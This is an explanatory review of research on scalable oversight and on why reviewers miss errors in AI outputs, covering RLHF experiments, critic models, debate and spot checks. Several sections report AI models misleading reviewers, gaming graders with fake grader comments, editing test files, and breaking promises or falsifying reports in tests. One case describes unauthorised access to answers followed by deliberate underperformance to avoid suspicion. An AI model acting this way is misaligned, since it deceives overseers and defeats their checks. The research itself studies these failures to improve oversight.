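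In this example, hidden errors fall from 10% of outputs to 9%. If the developer repeated the process 12 times and no new errors appeared, hidden errors would fall below 1%. But this assumes that reviewers approve every correct output. If the task is hard and they approve only 75% of the correct ones, they approve 69 outputs in total, eight of which contain a hidden error, so the share rises from 10% to 11.6%. An error becomes more common whenever reviewers approve a larger share of the outputs that contain it than of outputs overall.

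### When training makes a fault more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this rule. They study sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, but their result covers any fault that an output either has or lacks. For a given prompt, an ideal training process changes the share of outputs with the fault by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

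Here p is the share of outputs with the fault before training, m₁ is the average weight that training gives to those outputs, m₀ is the average weight it gives to the other outputs, and Z is the average weight over all outputs. In RLHF the weight is e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. In the example above, the weight is the chance of approval. If reviewers approve every right output, then for hidden errors p = 0.1, m₁ = 0.8, m₀ = 0.9 and Z = 0.89, so the share of hidden errors falls by one percentage point. If reviewers approve only 75% of the right outputs, m₀ drops to about 0.68 and Z to 0.69, and the share rises by 1.6 points.

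Because of the factor p(1 − p), training amplifies an error very little if the model almost never makes it at the start. Similarly, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning more accurately when they combined how common each behaviour was beforehand with how much the reward favoured it.

Stronger training can also spread a fault that weaker training would make rarer. Each output's weight grows exponentially with its score, so a few outputs with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. A fault that lowers the average score can therefore become more common if a few of the outputs that contain it score extremely well, as an unusually persuasive wrong answer might.

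Training can reinforce a bad habit even when the reward is accurate, if the habit often accompanies good outputs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included another person's suggested answer. When those suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. By the same mechanism, a model that earns approval for answers full of precise figures and citations might learn to supply them even when it has no source.

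### A test with human reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training of this kind makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. They distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness is what the developer wants. Careful reviewers without a time limit, or a full set of tests, can establish it.
- The human rating is the verdict of one person with limited time.
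- The training signal is an automatic substitute for the human rating, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

A model can score higher on its training signal without becoming more correct. If the signal shares the weaknesses of human reviewers, the model may also get better at convincing reviewers.

The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question about it with two possible answers, then chose one answer and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

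Wen and colleagues tried two training signals for the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of arguments from the same kind of task. The other imitated the votes of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. For programs, they had too few human ratings to build a signal this way. Reviewers in a pilot study had typically judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This signal had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different reviewers (0.63). True correctness had a lower correlation with the verdicts (0.49).

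The researchers then had people review outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programs, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Reviewers did not know which outputs came from the trained model, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

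| Task and training signal | Wrongful approval, before training | Wrongful approval, after training | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Reviewers approved more outputs after training, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but correctness barely improved. In the first row, reviewers did worse than chance after training.

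This effect is stronger than the one in the example with 100 outputs, where removing visible errors made wrongful approvals a larger share of a smaller number of errors. Here, the number of errors hardly changed. If half the answers in the second row were wrong both before and after training, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would have risen from about 23% to 35%. Wen and colleagues also calculated wrongful approval only on questions that the model got wrong both times. The increase therefore came from more convincing wrong answers to the same questions, and can't have come from the model learning to answer the easy questions and leaving only the hard ones.

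Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the task and signal, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs.

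Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and wrongful approval rose much less. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from flaws in the training signal rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong outputs changed

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. Some switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and some cited irrelevant or nonsensical evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and their evidence was more convincing even when the model had invented it.

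One question asked what would happen if funds moved towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The trained model supported the wrong answer with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The reviewer accepted the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. According to one quotation, open access would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's economy, "or 0.03 percent". But $25.8 million is 0.03% of $86 billion, and Australia's economy is more than ten times that size. A reviewer who checked that figure could have become suspicious without reading the passage.

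Training made the model better at passing the kind of test reviewers wrote. Its wrong programs often passed every one of a reviewer's tests, typically three to five, while wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. In one case, the reviewer caught the earlier model's wrong program but approved the trained model's, even though the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%.

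The programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests. They often looked first for lines that could crash on unusual inputs, such as one that reads past the end of a list, but the trained model wrote fewer of these. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give every customer change. The program written before training checked the previous two customers' bills even when there had been fewer than two, and the reviewer spotted the mistake easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the reviewer's tests.

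Most of these errors went beyond details. In the reading task the answer itself was wrong, and a program that fails three-quarters of its tests has more than a small flaw. The experiment therefore shows that training can make large errors look plausible, which is more worrying in one way, but it provides less evidence about single wrong figures in otherwise sound work.

### Missing passages and short time limits

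*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code behind the study and argues that serious bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the program that calculated the training signal received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but had no direct way to reward a correct answer. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. An AI model that compared the shortened and full passages rated the shortened text as insufficient to answer nearly nine in ten questions. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

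Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena signal, but gave both programs the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before it answered. Instead of stagnating, accuracy rose during training to about 70%, from a starting point they report as both 36% and 49%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the choice of model or instructions.

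In their replication, Chandna and colleagues did not have people review the new outputs, so we don't know whether the wrong ones became more convincing. They also did not repeat the experiment with the other reading signal or the programming task. They did find that the original programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they doubted that this accounted for most of the effect.

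Their critique includes a reply from Wen's team, who say they withheld the passage deliberately to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that many developers shorten their inputs in training. This defence is only partly convincing, because the human reviewers did have the passage and could search it, and the original paper presented its training as standard practice. The reading results are best understood as showing what can happen when approval does not depend on the source at all. The critics don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and the human reviewers' verdicts are still good evidence that the resulting arguments were persuasive.

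In the reading task, it is also unclear whether reviewers missed errors because they judged only the gist or because they lacked time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At the 327 words per minute that Schotter and colleagues measured for ordinary reading, a reviewer could read about a quarter of a passage in three minutes, even if she spent no time on the argument, so many reviewers probably never saw the sentence that would have settled the question.

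Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the reviewers' skill. They collected only overall verdicts, not separate judgments of each claim or quotation, and they suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would reduce the effect. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Today's models are far more capable, which could make them both more accurate and more persuasive when wrong.

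The programming signal has a different weakness because it gives full reward to a program that passes the two simplest tests, even if the program fails the other 32. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for handling harder inputs. A developer with a full set of tests would normally use it, but this signal resembled what the reviewers checked, and the result shows what to expect if developers rely on similarly brief checks.

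### AI graders and automatic checks

Developers now also train models with AI graders and with automatic checks, such as software tests or comparisons with a known answer. The selection argument applies to these methods too, but they may miss different errors than people do.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model, Flash Lite, as the grader. The grader read each solution and judged whether its final answer was correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Unlike the reward program in Wen's reading task, this grader saw the whole problem, and it could solve about two-thirds of such problems by itself.

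Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept increasing, because the model was learning to produce wrong solutions that the grader accepted. The model used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text written as if by the grader or another reviewer. The grader's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

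This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a grader even when the grader has all the information it needs. But many human reviewers would notice a solution containing fake grader comments, so people may still catch errors that fool an AI grader. The errors were wrong final answers, as in Wen's reading task, rather than small mistakes in otherwise sound solutions.

The model learned to exploit the grader faster when the grader compared two solutions side by side, much as Chatbot Arena's users do. Making the model write its solution in short numbered steps also led to lower accuracy, but the grader still judged only the final answer, so this did not test item-by-item review. Training the model to criticise solutions as well as write them worked better. The grader, which could read the criticisms, stayed reliable for longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%.

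Accuracy peaked higher still, at 77.3%, when the researchers replaced the grader with software that compared each answer with the right one. This check catches a wrong answer however well the solution is written, but it misses a faulty step that happens to lead to the right answer. Similarly, if a developer trained a model to write the forty-item brief and used software to compare every figure with its source, training would discourage wrong figures. But a citation that didn't support its claim could remain as hard to spot as before.

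### Models that side with their grader

A model can score well because it does what its developers want or because it does what its grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

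The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

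| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers or a fictional European law. Their preferences between those other parties changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

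The result comes from a single training run, and the increase was much clearer on some coding tests than on others. The released o3 may behave differently, since the researchers studied versions without safety training. The effect of training varied a good deal in other models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On one measure of coding style, that training increased the effect of the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

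None of this measures whether people miss more errors. It is relevant because a model guided by what its grader rewards has less reason to get a detail right if the grader is unlikely to check it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic reports that come closer to showing this. Early in training, some versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

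## Which aids help reviewers find more errors?

Scalable oversight starts from the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compare this to computer science, where the solutions to many problems are hard to find but easy to verify.

A reviewer can reject a piece of work after finding one error in its details, but has to rule out all such errors before approving it. For the forty-item brief, that means comparing every item with its source, which may take as long as writing the brief did.

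One way to help reviewers find more errors is to give them a smaller claim to check. Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. A reviewer has to redo the sum to check the answer. If someone tells her that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, she only has to check one column. But if nobody points out an error, she still doesn't know whether the sum is right.

### Critic models

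Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write criticisms of this kind about summaries. Reviewers read summaries of passages about 1,500 to 2,900 words long and listed every fault they could find. Some reviewers had eight criticisms from the model, and others had none. In one set of summaries, the writers had deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw.

| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
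|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Reviewers with help wrote more criticisms, and about the same share were valid, so false alarms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Unaided reviewers missed 73% of the planted flaws, even though they had the passage and no time limit. The instructions told reviewers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some may have skipped the relevant part. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional criticisms of ordinary summaries concerned minor faults, especially missing information.

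McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critics on Python code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. The researchers asked them to make sure an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that the contractors rated highly.

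In one of the paper's examples, a program should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`, so it checks whether the file's full path starts with those characters. The check looks right, but CriticGPT pointed out that it would also accept a file in a folder called `/safedir2`.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people made fewer comments. They also mention that some bugs were difficult and that people lacked some knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

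In another test, reviewers received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but not more so than CriticGPT's. People working alone invented the fewest bugs, CriticGPT invented the most, and people working with CriticGPT were in between. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms.

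Critiques that made more points caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

quality score + k × number of passages criticised.

The quality score is a model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique. A larger k favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues do not know which value of k would be best for training a model on the resulting reviews.

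### Errors in answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another reviewer checked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first reviewer had called flawless.

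The 24% covers only flawless-rated answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general, so the two percentages don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to find a serious problem. Suppose an unaided second reviewer would find a serious problem in 60 of 1,000 flawless-rated answers. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, then 24% of the flagged answers have a problem that the unaided reviewer would have found anyway. In that case, the critic has usefully identified which answers deserve a second look, but has not helped reviewers find more problems in a given answer. If it had instead flagged nearly all 1,000, the same 24% rate would mean that reviewers with critiques found serious problems in about 240 answers, compared with 60 for unaided reviewers.

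To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the same flagged answers to two groups, one with the critiques and one without. Some of the 24% may also be false alarms that a reviewer accepted because the critique was persuasive. The second reviewer found no serious problem in the other 76% of flagged cases, or about three for each confirmed problem.

### Limits of critics for code

Critics can help reviewers only with errors that the critics can find. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one and could not run the code. Critiques did not significantly help them choose, because the critic could not spot the bugs.

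More recent models can also miss errors that depend on specialised knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude caught every textbook error, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. A second set of five functions did calculations such as insurance premiums and tiered taxes. Claude caught three of these bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four of the five, but it never caught the fifth bug, a wrong method of estimating a rate between known values. Each time, it criticised an assumption about sorting but declared the function correct.

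Automatic tests written from a specification of what each function should do caught all the bugs in both sets. The samples are tiny, but the result makes sense because the specification gives the correct behaviour. The tests check code against it, much as a reviewer checks a figure in a brief against its source document. Without the specification, a critic has to know the field well enough to work out what the code should do.

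### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Two benchmarks from November 2026 measured how well AI systems find planted errors in whole papers. In one of them, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through several general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, one of the commercial tools, caught 30. Different systems caught different errors, so together they caught 93.

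The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, a plan published before collecting data. Without these, a careful reader would want to know whether the authors had tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. A reviewer who checks each sentence in turn may not notice the error, because it is a missing sentence.

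Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors. An editor who spent two minutes assessing each comment would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper. Many of the other comments may have been justified, since the papers already had other flaws before the errors were planted. An AI model also decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

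Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did measure false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy contained at most one error of each of four types. They tested 12 systems, and the table shows the detection rates of three of the strongest. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several AI models. Claude Code is a coding agent that can run programs and download papers.

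| Field and system | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Astrophysics, Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Machine learning, Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
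| Machine learning, Claude Code | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |

These systems found most of the wrong numbers, many of which contradicted something else in the paper. A subtle error might be a difference in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text. Human readers of clinical trial reports often missed conflicts of this kind.

Citation errors were the hardest for all three systems to find. A typical one misstated a cited paper's result or method, so a reviewer had to open the paper or already know it. Skepthical has to retrieve and read the cited papers, which explains its lead in astrophysics. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. In machine learning, forced retrieval gave no advantage, probably because the models already knew much of the literature. More of that field's citation errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, were also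 recognisable from general knowledge.

Detailed instructions more than doubled the share of errors that Claude Code found in tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. When they asked it only to write a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in astrophysics and 34% in machine learning. When they gave it detailed instructions for checking citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues, it found 61% and 73%. The model and its tools were the same, but with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran programs to check the papers' calculations. The share of its flags that were false also fell in both fields.

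This resembles the experiment in which programmers found far more security flaws when the researchers told them to look for some. It suggests that an AI system asked for an overall review also leaves many details unchecked that it could check. However, some of the gap may come from the format of the answer, since referee reports usually focus on the main points and may omit small mistakes that the system had detected.

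To count false alarms, the researchers ran the systems on unaltered copies and had AI models and automatic checks assess the flags. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for every system except two small models that also found almost no errors. In machine learning, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false for most systems, but one system reached 22.7%. Objections to mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems.

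Some false alarms are hard to recognise because they are so specific. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers the text of papers without the figures, and a few still criticised the figures. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro had not seen a paper's plots but objected that they were two-dimensional while a caption mentioned a z-axis.

Neither of the two November benchmarks had human reviewers use the AI's comments. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers do some checks that people seldom do, such as opening the authors' code. But an editor benefits only if she can tell which objections are good.

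### When the AI's explanation is wrong

For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be difficult, and verifying each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

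| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took less than half the time. But people who read a wrong explanation did much worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently did not become suspicious. Many said explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

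The averages can make explanations look better as AI improves. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, explanations would lead to higher average accuracy than passages whenever ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time, but people reading them would still accept about two-thirds of its mistakes. The column for wrong explanations matters most to someone trying to catch the remaining errors in a brief that is already 98% accurate.

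Participants relied less on wrong explanations when they saw arguments for and against the claim side by side, or when they saw the explanation along with the passages. Neither group did better overall than people who read only the passages.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at which parts of an AI's answer help and which mislead. People checked sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, using web searches and, in most groups, information from an AI fact-checker. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

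Showing people the search results and relevant quotations, but not the AI's verdict, worked best. When the verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

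The researchers later repeated the experiment with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, while showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An aid that helps beginners may therefore not help experienced reviewers, and may even make them less accurate.

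AI recommendations can still help reviewers who over-rely on them when the AI is much better than the reviewers at the task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked whether court filings met a list of legal requirements. (A default judgment is a ruling against someone who failed to respond to a lawsuit.) The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. People who saw its recommendations accepted some wrong ones but caught most of its mistakes, and the recommendations corrected more human errors than they caused.

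*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people's judgments were less independent of the model's. People saw the two answers GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation, for 122 questions about which the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People also gave the model's first suggestion too much weight, even when the second was right.

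### Splitting a task into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average. GPT-5-mini answered them all and gave each answer a confidence score. People then answered the parts with scores below 80% and could change the model's other answers. Finally, the model combined these answers into one.

Compared with that of people who answered the whole question unaided, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on questions about long texts, 18 points higher on very difficult academic questions and 10 points higher on questions that required a web search, but 41.7 points lower on graduate-level science questions. The 122 questions came from eight sets, so each difference depends on only a few answers.

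It is also unclear how much people contributed. On the questions about long texts, the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so the model's own answers probably account for nearly all of the 25-point gain. Where people answered more parts, as in the web searches, the gain was smaller.

Unlike item-by-item review, this method has the model select which parts a person checks. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong figure, nobody has to check that figure. Si's results suggest another risk, that a reviewer who can see the model's answers to the other parts may simply trust them.

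### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each debater win, so the debate should reveal errors that the judge would have missed. Each debater can also rebut the other's false objections, a check that is missing when a critic model works alone. The method works only if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it convincingly.

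*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each question was about little-known developments in science and technology and had one true and one false answer. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each making three arguments of up to 100 words.

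In the main experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the two answers. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but accuracy started below 50%, so random guessing between the two answers would also have raised it. Only about 90 people took part in this condition, so the final figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way and is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for those who were more confident, was more accurate, at 65.3%.

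Other experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 and found that debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. But in Jain's study, people who saw one AI argument for each verdict did no better than people without help. Those arguments included no replies, so the debaters could not expose each other's errors.

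Debate seems most useful when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Debate helped because the debaters quoted relevant passages. In mathematics and programming, its advantage over a single adviser was smaller. Carro and colleagues likewise report that when judges have the same information as the debaters, debate does not consistently beat having the judges answer directly.

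A single adviser can do more harm as it becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* cites research by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, whichever answer the adviser defended, so the judges' accuracy fell. This is a reason to give reviewers two opposing arguments rather than one persuasive one.

These experiments all asked people to choose between two answers to one question, not to find a small error in a longer piece of work. For the forty-item brief, one debater could name an item as wrong, the other could defend it, and the judge could check it against its source. Researchers would still have to test how many errors such a debate reveals and how many false objections the judge accepts.

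### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach is to change the work so that its errors are easier to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied solutions to school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to reach the right answer, it became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

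To counter this, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller model, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers.
2. The prover practised two roles. In its helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In its sneaky role, it had to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

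Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1. A solution fits its role if it is correct when the prover is helpful or wrong when the prover is sneaky. The reward has to meet two conditions. Every solution that fits its role earns more than any solution that does not, and among those that fit, a higher v earns more. A simple reward that meets both conditions is

reward = 1 + v if the solution fits its role, and 0 otherwise.

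A helpful prover therefore gets no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing, which is the main difference from training on approval alone. In the sneaky role, the prover produces new wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from, which makes the verifier harder to fool.

As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the researchers had trained it only against a small AI model. The helpful prover also learned to solve more problems, but it remained less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

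People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because its errors grew subtler. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' results. The smaller verifier became more robust over the same rounds, but people had no comparable training.

In this form, the method also needs problems with known answers, so it is difficult to apply to a brief with no answer key. A developer could still check the brief's figures against their sources and reward the model for showing where each one came from.

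*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The rewriting made solutions clearer without reducing accuracy, but the researchers left tests with human readers to future work, so they do not know whether people catch more errors in the rewritten solutions.

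## How should a limited amount of checking be spent?

Even with a good critic model, a reviewer may have time to check only some of the items. She could pick them at random, start with the most important ones, or keep going until more checking is no longer worth the effort. The best choice depends on whether she wants to estimate how good the work is in general or find out if this particular piece contains an error.

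### Random spot checks

If N items contain k errors and a reviewer checks m of the items at random, the chance that she checks at least one of the errors is

1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m).

Here C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N, and C(N−k, m) is the number of ways to choose m items that are all right. For the forty-item brief, this gives:

| Items checked | Brief has one error | Two errors | Three errors |
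|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 59% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | 99% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a single error among the 40 items, she would have to check 38 of them. The table's figures also hold only if she recognises every error she checks. If she recognises only 70% of them, she has a 17.5% chance of catching a single error with ten checks.

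A spot check that finds no errors is weak evidence that a brief has none. If 2% of items are wrong, 55% of 40-item briefs contain an error. After a reviewer checks ten items and finds them all right, there is still a 45% chance of an error among the other 30.

Spot checks are much better for estimating average quality than for finding every error. A reviewer who checks ten items in each of 100 briefs sees 1,000 items, about 20 of them wrong, so she can estimate the error rate at about 2%, give or take one percentage point. (Krishna's raters could likewise compare AI systems by judging half of each summary.) But the 100 briefs contain about 80 errors, and she has missed about 60 of them. Her sample would help a manager decide whether to keep using the AI model, but it would be little help to someone about to act on one of the briefs.

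A reviewer who knows what the brief is for can choose what to check better than random selection would. If the recommendation depends on the infection rate, she should check that figure first. Random checks are still useful for finding errors where she would not think to look. They also make it harder for a model trained on her verdicts to learn which items it can safely get wrong.

### When to stop checking

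Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search and works out how long it should last. A draft contains a serious error with probability q. If it does, the chance that the reviewer finds the error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, she finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 98% within twenty. The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on search, and it suits someone who looks steadily without knowing where the target is.

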